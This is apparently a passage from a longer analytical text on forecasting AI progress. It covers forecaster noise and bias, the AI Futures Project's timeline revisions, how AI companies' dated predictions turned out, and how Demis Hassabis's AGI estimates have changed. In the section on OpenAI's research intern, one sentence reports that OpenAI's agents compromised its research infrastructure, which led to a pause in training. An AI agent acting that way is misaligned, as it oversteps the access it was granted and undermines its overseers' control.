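In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) estimated how much bias, lack of information and noise each reduced the accuracy of the same tournament's forecasters. They defined bias as putting the probability of change consistently too high or too low, information as the part of a forecaster's judgement that varies with the outcome, and noise as the part whose variation is unrelated to the outcome. They analysed forecasts made thirty days before each question was settled. Removing all the noise would have cut the Brier score by about 50%. Removing all the bias would have cut it by about 25%, as would supplying perfect information.

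Most groups of volunteers put too much probability on change, which happened in only about a fifth of cases. Superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's volunteers, had almost no such bias when they worked in teams. They also had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals and just over a quarter of the noise. The lower noise accounted for about half of their advantage. An hour of probability training, designed to reduce bias, worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

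These figures cannot go straight into the earlier formula for how much weight a revision deserves, because Satopää and colleagues count some persistent errors as noise. If a volunteer misreads a question on the first day and never notices, her error is in all of her forecasts and cancels out when a reader subtracts one from another.

The superforecasters also pushed their probabilities too close to zero in the last ten days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to come first, because someone who lowers a forecast from 5% to 0.5% scores slightly better nearly every time and much worse only occasionally.

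### Forecasters who expected too little of AI

Tournament questions usually close within months, while forecasts about AI run for years, and experts and superforecasters have tended to underestimate its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and surveys, asked how well AI would do by June 2025 on three tests, of mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts. Domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI achieved, and superforecasters had assigned lower ones (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). None of these is a terrible miss on its own, since events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, but all three erred in the same direction. In a separate study of biological risks, most experts did not expect AI to cross one important threshold until 2030, and it had already done so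 in early 2025.

A survey in spring 2026 ran into the same problem before it closed. It asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. This is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the forecasters had expected by the end of the year had come in under three weeks.

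The same survey asked when AI would reach a horizon of eight hours. Experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. If the horizon doubled every four or five months, roughly the recent pace, it would pass eight hours around the end of 2026.

The institute also asked panelists to repeat a summer 2025 forecast of how important AI would be by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved in the direction that the earlier misses suggested, and the superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, closed about half the gap with the experts.

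The same people answered both times, so a change in membership cannot explain the rise, as it can with the Federal Reserve's dots. Individual answers were much less orderly, with 15% of panelists raising their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowering it by more than a level. One panelist's revision would have been of little use to a reader, and the average was useful mainly because so much of the variation cancelled out.

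The survey gives dates for AGI itself, but no revisions. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the experts' forecasts imply that AGI becomes more likely than not by about 2057. The question was also about when most panelists would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than its arrival.

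### The AI Futures Project

The best-documented series of revisions about AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group sells no AI but proposes regulation, so it is not wholly disinterested. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027.

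Many readers took 2027 as the authors' forecast. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that it was the most likely year and that their median dates were later, much as the engineer's average completion date in the earlier example was later than her most likely one. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

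The group has since given dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, is AI so good at research that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

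| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Turn of 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The first two rows give Kokotajlo's dates for different milestones, AGI and then an Automated Coder. The second date is more than a year later, which understates the delay because an Automated Coder should arrive before AGI.

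At the turn of 2025–26, the group moved its dates later and introduced a new forecasting model. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had overestimated the speed of progress, while events in the same months showed that the institute's experts and superforecasters had underestimated it.

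The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives several reasons for moving the Automated Coder dates about a year and a half earlier. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measure and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

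The last of these reasons is a judgement about a single model, and it had a large effect. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that is a little over six months, or roughly a third of his eighteen-month revision. (The group's model lets the trend speed up, so the true share is probably somewhat smaller.)

**Slightly earlier, in August.** The AI Futures Project added two new methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, and that an Automated Coder would multiply it by about 20. The model assumes that the speed-up minus one, which was then 1, grows exponentially. Getting from 1 to 19 takes

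log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings

and at his estimate of five months each, the date is spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would give late 2027. All three methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The same people chose the inputs to all three, though, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

That update also changed what the dates meant. The authors had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed no slowdown. From August, all the dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even without new evidence.

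Forecasts moved earlier again in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. That implies AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Based on this evidence, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

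METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. If AI causes the same share of the acceleration throughout, its own contribution could be between about 1.2 and 2.4. The authors published quickly because of the urgency and said their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Press reports have misstated these dates. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about their later dates. In October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. But 2027 was the scenario's most likely year, not his median, so he had not moved his median by seven years. By the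 time the article appeared, he had also moved his dates earlier twice.

### Many forecasters moving together

Other forecasters changed direction too, as the AI Futures Project did. In April 2026 one forecaster posted a chart on an online forum, covering people who had dated AGI at least twice and had given some idea of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025 everyone who revised their date moved it later except the writer Benjamin Todd. Those who moved later included Kokotajlo, Lifland, the superforecaster Peter Wildeford and the community of the forecasting website Metaculus. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier, including the chart's author.

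The author listed several weaknesses. The forecasters defined AGI differently, and some changed their own definitions between forecasts. The chart includes forecasts that use any definition close to AI doing most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and the author admits to having been generous. It rounds every forecast to one of four dates, so one from August 2025 appears under late 2025. Many forecasters did not give an 80% range, so the author had to guess one. These weaknesses should not change the direction of a large revision, but they could produce a small one.

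The unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the observations are not independent. The forecasters read the same results and often one another's posts, and Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model. The same was true of Nordhaus's fifty-one correlations, fifty of which were positive: they were not independent either.

Some of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. The April update gives a little weight to company researchers who still expected automated research sooner than the authors did. The August update draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff. A reader who treats an independent forecaster's revision as confirmation of a company's optimism may therefore be counting some of the same evidence twice.

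### News or overreaction

Moving a forecast later one year and earlier the next looks like overreaction to the most recent models. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. One model's release is weak evidence about a date several years away, so a reader might discount Kokotajlo's reaction to Claude Opus 4.6. A year of consistent measurements is much stronger evidence, and forecasters may have responded too little to it.

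Some of the movement is noise. In a comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster placed his own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Without any news in between, he looked at his numbers again, decided that he was close to Lifland, and added that his views were not very stable.

The size of the reversals is not suspicious in itself, because these forecasters are so uncertain. Kokotajlo has published an 80% range for very capable AI that runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. If the distribution were roughly bell-shaped, a range of 23 years would imply a standard deviation of about nine years, though his is lopsided, so this is only a guide. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecast is a mean, the expected squared revision equals the expected fall in variance. A revision of a year and a half would then correspond to a fall of less than 3% in the variance, so an honest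 forecaster could make many such revisions in either direction.

The order of the revisions is more informative. If forecasters had overreacted in April 2026, their next revisions should have tended toward later dates. METR's result for Mythos came a month later and pointed to faster progress, and the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in August and again in November. This looks more like the small steps of economic forecasters than like overreaction, although three moves by one group are too few to establish a habit. The reversal of the 2025 move fits overreaction better, since by April 2026 the group's dates had moved back to between its first ones and those of late 2025.

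The chart's author concluded from the pattern that other people's revisions are a reason to revise at once. This is sound if those people have seen something new, but if they are mostly following one another, revising with them makes the next shared reversal larger.

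## AI companies' dated predictions and how they turned out

Most forecasts of AGI are not yet due, so nobody can say how wrong they are. But AI companies have also made shorter-range predictions, and the dates for several of them have passed. The companies were not always too optimistic. Forecasts about how much people would use AI mostly came true six months late or more, but OpenAI says it met a target for its own research on time, and its forecast about scientific discoveries was too cautious by more than a year.

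The predictions below come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each has a date and an outcome that outsiders can at least partly check. Google DeepMind has given outsiders less to check. In 2025 its head, Demis Hassabis, predicted AGI in five to ten years, so his prediction is not due before 2030.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in November 2025, gives the full quotation. The 90 percent prediction was due by September 2025 at the latest, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant.

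If he meant all the code in the world, he was far off. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code companies put to use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but better data would be unlikely to close so large a gap.

If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, his forecast missed by less. In October 2025 he suggested to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it had come true at Anthropic. Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and a later figure from Anthropic supports him. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.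 The share may be higher if it includes throwaway scripts that nobody merges.

The forecast came true sooner for some engineers. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code for more than two months by late January 2026. The forecast therefore came true for him around November 2025, about two months late. It was at least eight months late for Anthropic as a whole, unless "more than 80%" already meant 90%, and later still for the rest of the world.

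The 90% figure also sounded more dramatic than it was. Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because people produce a lot of low-value code when code is easy to produce. In late 2025 Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster. Amodei said that a company where AI writes 90% of the code needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. The prediction would therefore have misled anyone who read it as a forecast about jobs, even if it had come true on time.

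### Agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task in many steps.) The part about what companies produce is a real prediction, but the part about joining the workforce was almost certain to come true. Altman wrote "may" and "first", so a single useful agent would satisfy it, and programmers were using coding agents in 2025.

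OpenAI should have been one of the first companies where the prediction came true. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. An agent can run all night without producing anything useful, so running time doesn't measure output. But agents can't have changed a company's output much while they were barely running, so even at OpenAI the prediction was probably about six months late.

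### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman held a livestream about two internal targets. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes them as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company might be quite wrong about the dates.

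On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the results itself.

OpenAI released more detailed figures in November. They give the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

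| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers were delegating different tasks by October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

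The definition mentions tasks of a few days, while the table stops at eight hours. In October the success rate fell by about a quarter when task length doubled. If it kept falling at that rate, agents would complete roughly 20% of tasks that take a person two to four working days. That would be a poor result for an autonomous worker, but the definition allows for human direction, which real interns also get. In the half-year to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI probably met the target on time by its own definition, though someone who expected an intern that could work alone for a week would disagree.

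The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the table, success rates rose between March and October by about as much as they fall when tasks become four times as long, so the length of task that agents can handle was doubling about every three and a half months. As a rough projection, if that trend holds for another seventeen months and was not caused by the mix of tasks, agents would complete nearly half of all two-to-three-week tasks unaided. They would still fall short of running a research project that lasts several months, though OpenAI now describes its goal as a researcher that works under human supervision.

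OpenAI may also decide to go slower. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki said in September he hoped the industry would slow down. OpenAI could therefore miss its 2028 prediction because it chose to slow down, which would be weak evidence about its ability to forecast.

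### Claims that were too cautious

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI also expected AI to be capable of "very small" scientific discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

AI passed the later milestone in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science reported the result). Its agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and showed that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in the theory of computation. OpenAI has also announced new results in geometry and cryptography. In October, the company withdrew three other mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, but the error does not affect these results.

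OpenAI's forecast was at least fifteen months too late for mathematics, though "fairly confident by 2028" may have been a cautious date rather than its best guess. A reader who routinely added a year or two to AI companies' predictions would have expected such results around 2029 or 2030.

Companies can also understate what their systems are already doing. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"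 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. A company whose safety policy depends on such a threshold has a reason to report a number below it, just as a company raising money has a reason to predict an early date.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's most ambitious prediction, about "powerful AI", is almost due. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defined the term as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would be able to do anything a person can do at a computer and work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. Its owners would be able to run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

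Anthropic stated the date with different degrees of confidence. In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Only the company's blog post about that submission committed it to a date: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt found that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had confirmed a similar prediction in September 2025, which Greenblatt took to mean a probability of about 50%.

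Greenblatt then turned the definition into a test. He thought that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because that would require much faster progress than past trends suggested.

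Anthropic had published few interim predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what 2026 should look like if the company was right. He took the AI 2027 scenario, compressed its timeline to about 60% of its original length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. The last column compares his milestones with what happened.

| Date | What the timeline required | Position in early December 2026 |
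|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI succeeds at most engineering tasks that take a day | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October |
| June 2026 | AI succeeds at most two-week tasks and usually writes production-ready software for running a model | 25% success at OpenAI on software of that kind in October |
| September 2026 | AI succeeds at most tasks that take many months | Well short on OpenAI's figures |
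| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects from scratch if the result is easy to check | AI could often do this by the spring |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | No public sign of it |
| February 2027 | AI research fully automated | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The comparison is loose because OpenAI's figures cover research tasks that staff chose to delegate, whereas Greenblatt meant a random sample of engineering tasks. Even so, agents at OpenAI seem closer to his own forecast. He expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 in the table, about nine months behind the timeline.

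He was too cautious about AI progress on easily checked work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records that he had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a good deal faster. The autumn milestone had arrived about six months early. He had also projected that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours in May. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from threefold before 2024.

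The mathematical proofs fit the same pattern. They plainly satisfy the part of Amodei's definition about proving unsolved theorems. But a computer can check a proof, just as a set of tests can check a program, and AI companies can train models on such tasks by letting them try until they succeed. Much of the work in Greenblatt's test can't be checked this way. In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' research judgement.

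How much AI speeds up engineers is harder to grade, because there is no agreed way to measure it and estimates range from almost no speed-up to more than the timeline predicted. The timeline predicted that AI would make engineers 1.8 times as fast in March and almost three times as fast in June. In April Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about four times as fast, and in August Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were twice as fast. A METR experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part.

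The best evidence for Anthropic is METR's November estimate, which implies that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's staff reached it after eleven weeks at the company. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that engineers would have to be about ten times as fast for AI to speed up progress by that much. Either AI was helping with much more than engineering, or his conversion was too pessimistic, or METR's estimate is too high. The benchmark growth behind METR's estimate drops from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.4 times when the analysis covers every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

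### What could still settle it

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI was likely if the trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which already allows for a later date (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026)).

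A rough extrapolation makes full automation of AI research by early 2027 look less absurd than it did a year ago. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The odds rose about 35-fold, from about 0.01 to 0.35. Another 35-fold rise over the next six months would put Claude in the lead on about 92% of the work by February 2027, the month in which Greenblatt's timeline has AI research fully automated. But "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the last few tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

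The other calculation uses the AI 2027 scenario, in which Greenblatt placed powerful AI at about September 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated a five-month lead over the scenario, which would move that date to April 2027. However, this is only one measure, and they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which Greenblatt considers a lower bar than powerful AI, at some point in 2027. If the chance of reaching that milestone is spread over the whole year, powerful AI has less than an even chance of arriving by the end of June.

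Greenblatt said in 2025 that if the timeline held through June 2026, he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15%. The timeline held only partly. The probability is now likely above 6% and well below the 50% he attributed to Anthropic, but other observers put more weight on the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away.

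The public may not be able to tell right away whether a prediction about powerful AI has come true. A company could use such AI internally for some time before releasing it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How scorecards choose their claims

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026 and found that one had come true. The four misses were Amodei's 90% figure, Altman's prediction about agents, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast that came true was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win a gold medal at the International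 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The site logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and that rule affects the score. Suppose an executive predicts when ten milestones will be reached, and half the dates are too early and half too late. Journalists repeat the three most startling dates, which are nearly always the earliest. A scorecard built from those three will make the executive look far too optimistic, although the executive has no bias. OpenAI's intern target and its forecast about discoveries, both less startling, are not among the twelve.

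Deadlines also affect which results a scorecard shows early on. Claims about next year come due before claims about 2035, so an early scorecard contains mostly bold, short-term forecasts. Long-range forecasts push the success rate the other way, because they can come true ahead of their date but can't fail until it arrives. At first, they can appear only as hits or as pending. Which effect is larger depends on the mix of claims. With only five results, the record is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

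Companies select too. OpenAI announced that it had met its intern target, whereas nobody publishes a post about a target they quietly dropped.

### The usual size of the error

The table lists the settled predictions with approximate dates. The 90% forecast appears as two claims because their outcomes differ so much.

| Prediction | Due | Came true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code, for leading engineers | September 2025 | About November 2025 | 2 months late |
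| AI writes 90% of code, at Anthropic | September 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | 8 months late or more |
| Agents change what companies produce | End of 2025 | About mid-2026, at OpenAI | 6 months late |
| Automated research intern | September 2026 | September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's definition |
| Very small discoveries | End of 2026 | By September 2026 | On time |
| More significant discoveries | 2028 | September 2026 | At least 15 months early |

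The two late forecasts about ordinary use came true after roughly 1.5 and 2.3 times the promised time. If Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI, made two years ahead, were off by the same proportion, powerful AI would arrive between early 2028 and late 2029. That range is a guide at most, because it comes from two cases and powerful AI is defined by what a system can do, not by how many people use it. For the one forecast here that was purely about capability, adding time would have increased the error.

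Companies' targets for things they control held up better than their claims about the wider world. OpenAI could assign staff and computers to its intern, and in October 2025 it could already see models that the public could not, but companies can't make other firms reorganise their work. Part of this advantage comes from companies deciding what counts as meeting their own targets. Tesla also opened its Austin robotaxi service on the promised date, but with a safety monitor in every car. An outside grader using a definition fixed in advance might have judged both targets late, and the March 2028 target would be worth grading the same way.

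## Changes in AI leaders' estimates of when AGI will arrive

The heads of AI companies often change their estimates of when AGI will arrive, and the changes are useful if they are more than offhand remarks. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, is the best person to start with because he gives an estimate almost whenever someone asks and says his definition of AGI has never changed.

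### Ten estimates from Demis Hassabis

In October 2026 Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the newspaper compared this with his estimate of three to five years from earlier in 2026, so his timeline seemed to have shortened. The table lists the new estimate with his earlier ones. The last column gives the middle of each range or, where he said "within five years", the end of the five years.

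| Said in | Estimate | Calendar range | Single date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 | Early 2029 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | Spring 2030 to spring 2035 | Autumn 2032 |
| January 2026, debate | Even chance by the end of the decade | – | End of 2030 |
| January 2026, interview | Five to ten years | Early 2031 to early 2036 | Mid-2033 |
| 17 February 2026 | Five to eight years | Early 2031 to early 2034 | Mid-2032 |
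| 19 February 2026 | Within five years | By early 2031 | Early 2031 |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 | Spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | Mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Two to five years | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | Early 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Spring 2029 |

Hassabis's October 2026 range lies entirely inside the one he gave the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in January 2025 (Kantrowitz 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), but its midpoint is about three months later. His estimated wait for AGI fell from about four years to two and a half. That is a drop of about eighteen months, which is less than the twenty-one months that passed between the two estimates.

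The comparison with "three to five years" is harder to check. The closest match in his own words from 2026 is what he told an audience at Stanford in May. The university's automated transcript (McDowell, 2026) prints the date as "20, 30", but Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes it as "2030 plus or minus a year", which was roughly three to five years away at the time. His October date was fourteen months earlier than the one he gave at Stanford and more than four years earlier than the one in his January 2026 interview. The October statement can therefore look like a large cut, a modest one or no change, depending on which earlier statement a journalist compares it with.

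### How noisy he is

Twice in early 2026, Hassabis gave two different estimates within days of each other, which makes it possible to estimate his noise directly. At a Davos session with Dario Amodei of Anthropic in January, the moderator reminded Hassabis that he had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In an interview that week he said five to ten years (printed in full in Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). If the decade ends with 2030, the two answers are about two and a half years apart.

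Kahn (2026) reported both figures in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He gave the first as a 50% chance "within the decade", which a reader could easily take to mean within ten years.

The second pair comes from a summit in India in February. On Tuesday, Hassabis said "maybe in the next five to eight years" (Panda, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts artificial general intelligence within 8 yrs*). On Thursday, he said "maybe within the next five years" (Outlook Business, *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*). The table's single dates for these two statements are a year and a half apart.

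If his honest estimate did not change within days, the squared gap between two such statements averages twice the noise variance. With two pairs,

V_n = (2.5² + 1.5²) / (2 × 2) = 2.1

so the noise in one statement has a standard deviation of about a year and a half. That is three times the figure in the worked example at the start, and two pairs can only give a rough idea. A slightly longer gap points the same way. Between January and March 2025 his date moved more than three and a half years later. In the Davos interview he recalled that talk of a plateau around then had puzzled his company, because internally it was "always" seeing great improvements. It is hard to see what he could have learned in those two months to justify the move.

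### How far a reader should move

The weight formula also needs the variances of honest changes and of changes in bias. Assume that over nine months Hassabis's honest date changes with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, about as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates in early 2026, and that his bias changes by 0.5 years. Comparing the October statement with the January interview then gives a weight of

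2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25 + 4.5) = 0.32

A better comparison uses the average of his four estimates from January and February 2026, which is early 2032. Averaging the four cuts their share of the noise to a quarter, so the weight rises to 0.42. For other intervals, the table scales the variances of the honest changes and the bias with the time elapsed.

| October 2026 compared with | Revision | Weight | Likely honest change |
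|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 months later | 0.51 | 6 weeks later |
| January 2026, interview only | 4.3 years earlier | 0.32 | 16 months earlier |
| January and February 2026, average | 2.8 years earlier | 0.42 | 14 months earlier |
| May 2026 | 14 months earlier | 0.21 | 3 months earlier |

Together, the rows suggest that his private date moved later during 2025 and then earlier by a little over a year in 2026. Independent AI forecasters changed their estimates in much the same way.

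The likely change depends on the noise. In the third row, it would be 20 months if the noise were one year instead of one and a half, and 10 months if the noise were two years.

These figures estimate how far Hassabis changed his mind. A reader should change hers by less, because he reads the same test results as everyone else. If she follows those results, and her estimate already reflects three quarters of what changed his mind, she should bring her own date forward by three or four months. The three quarters is a guess, but a figure much below half is hard to defend for a reader who follows the results.

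### Amodei, Altman and Musk

The other three leaders give fewer usable dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, seldom say precisely what they mean by AGI.

| Speaker | Said in | Date | What had to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | AI smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Early 2027 to early 2028 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks |
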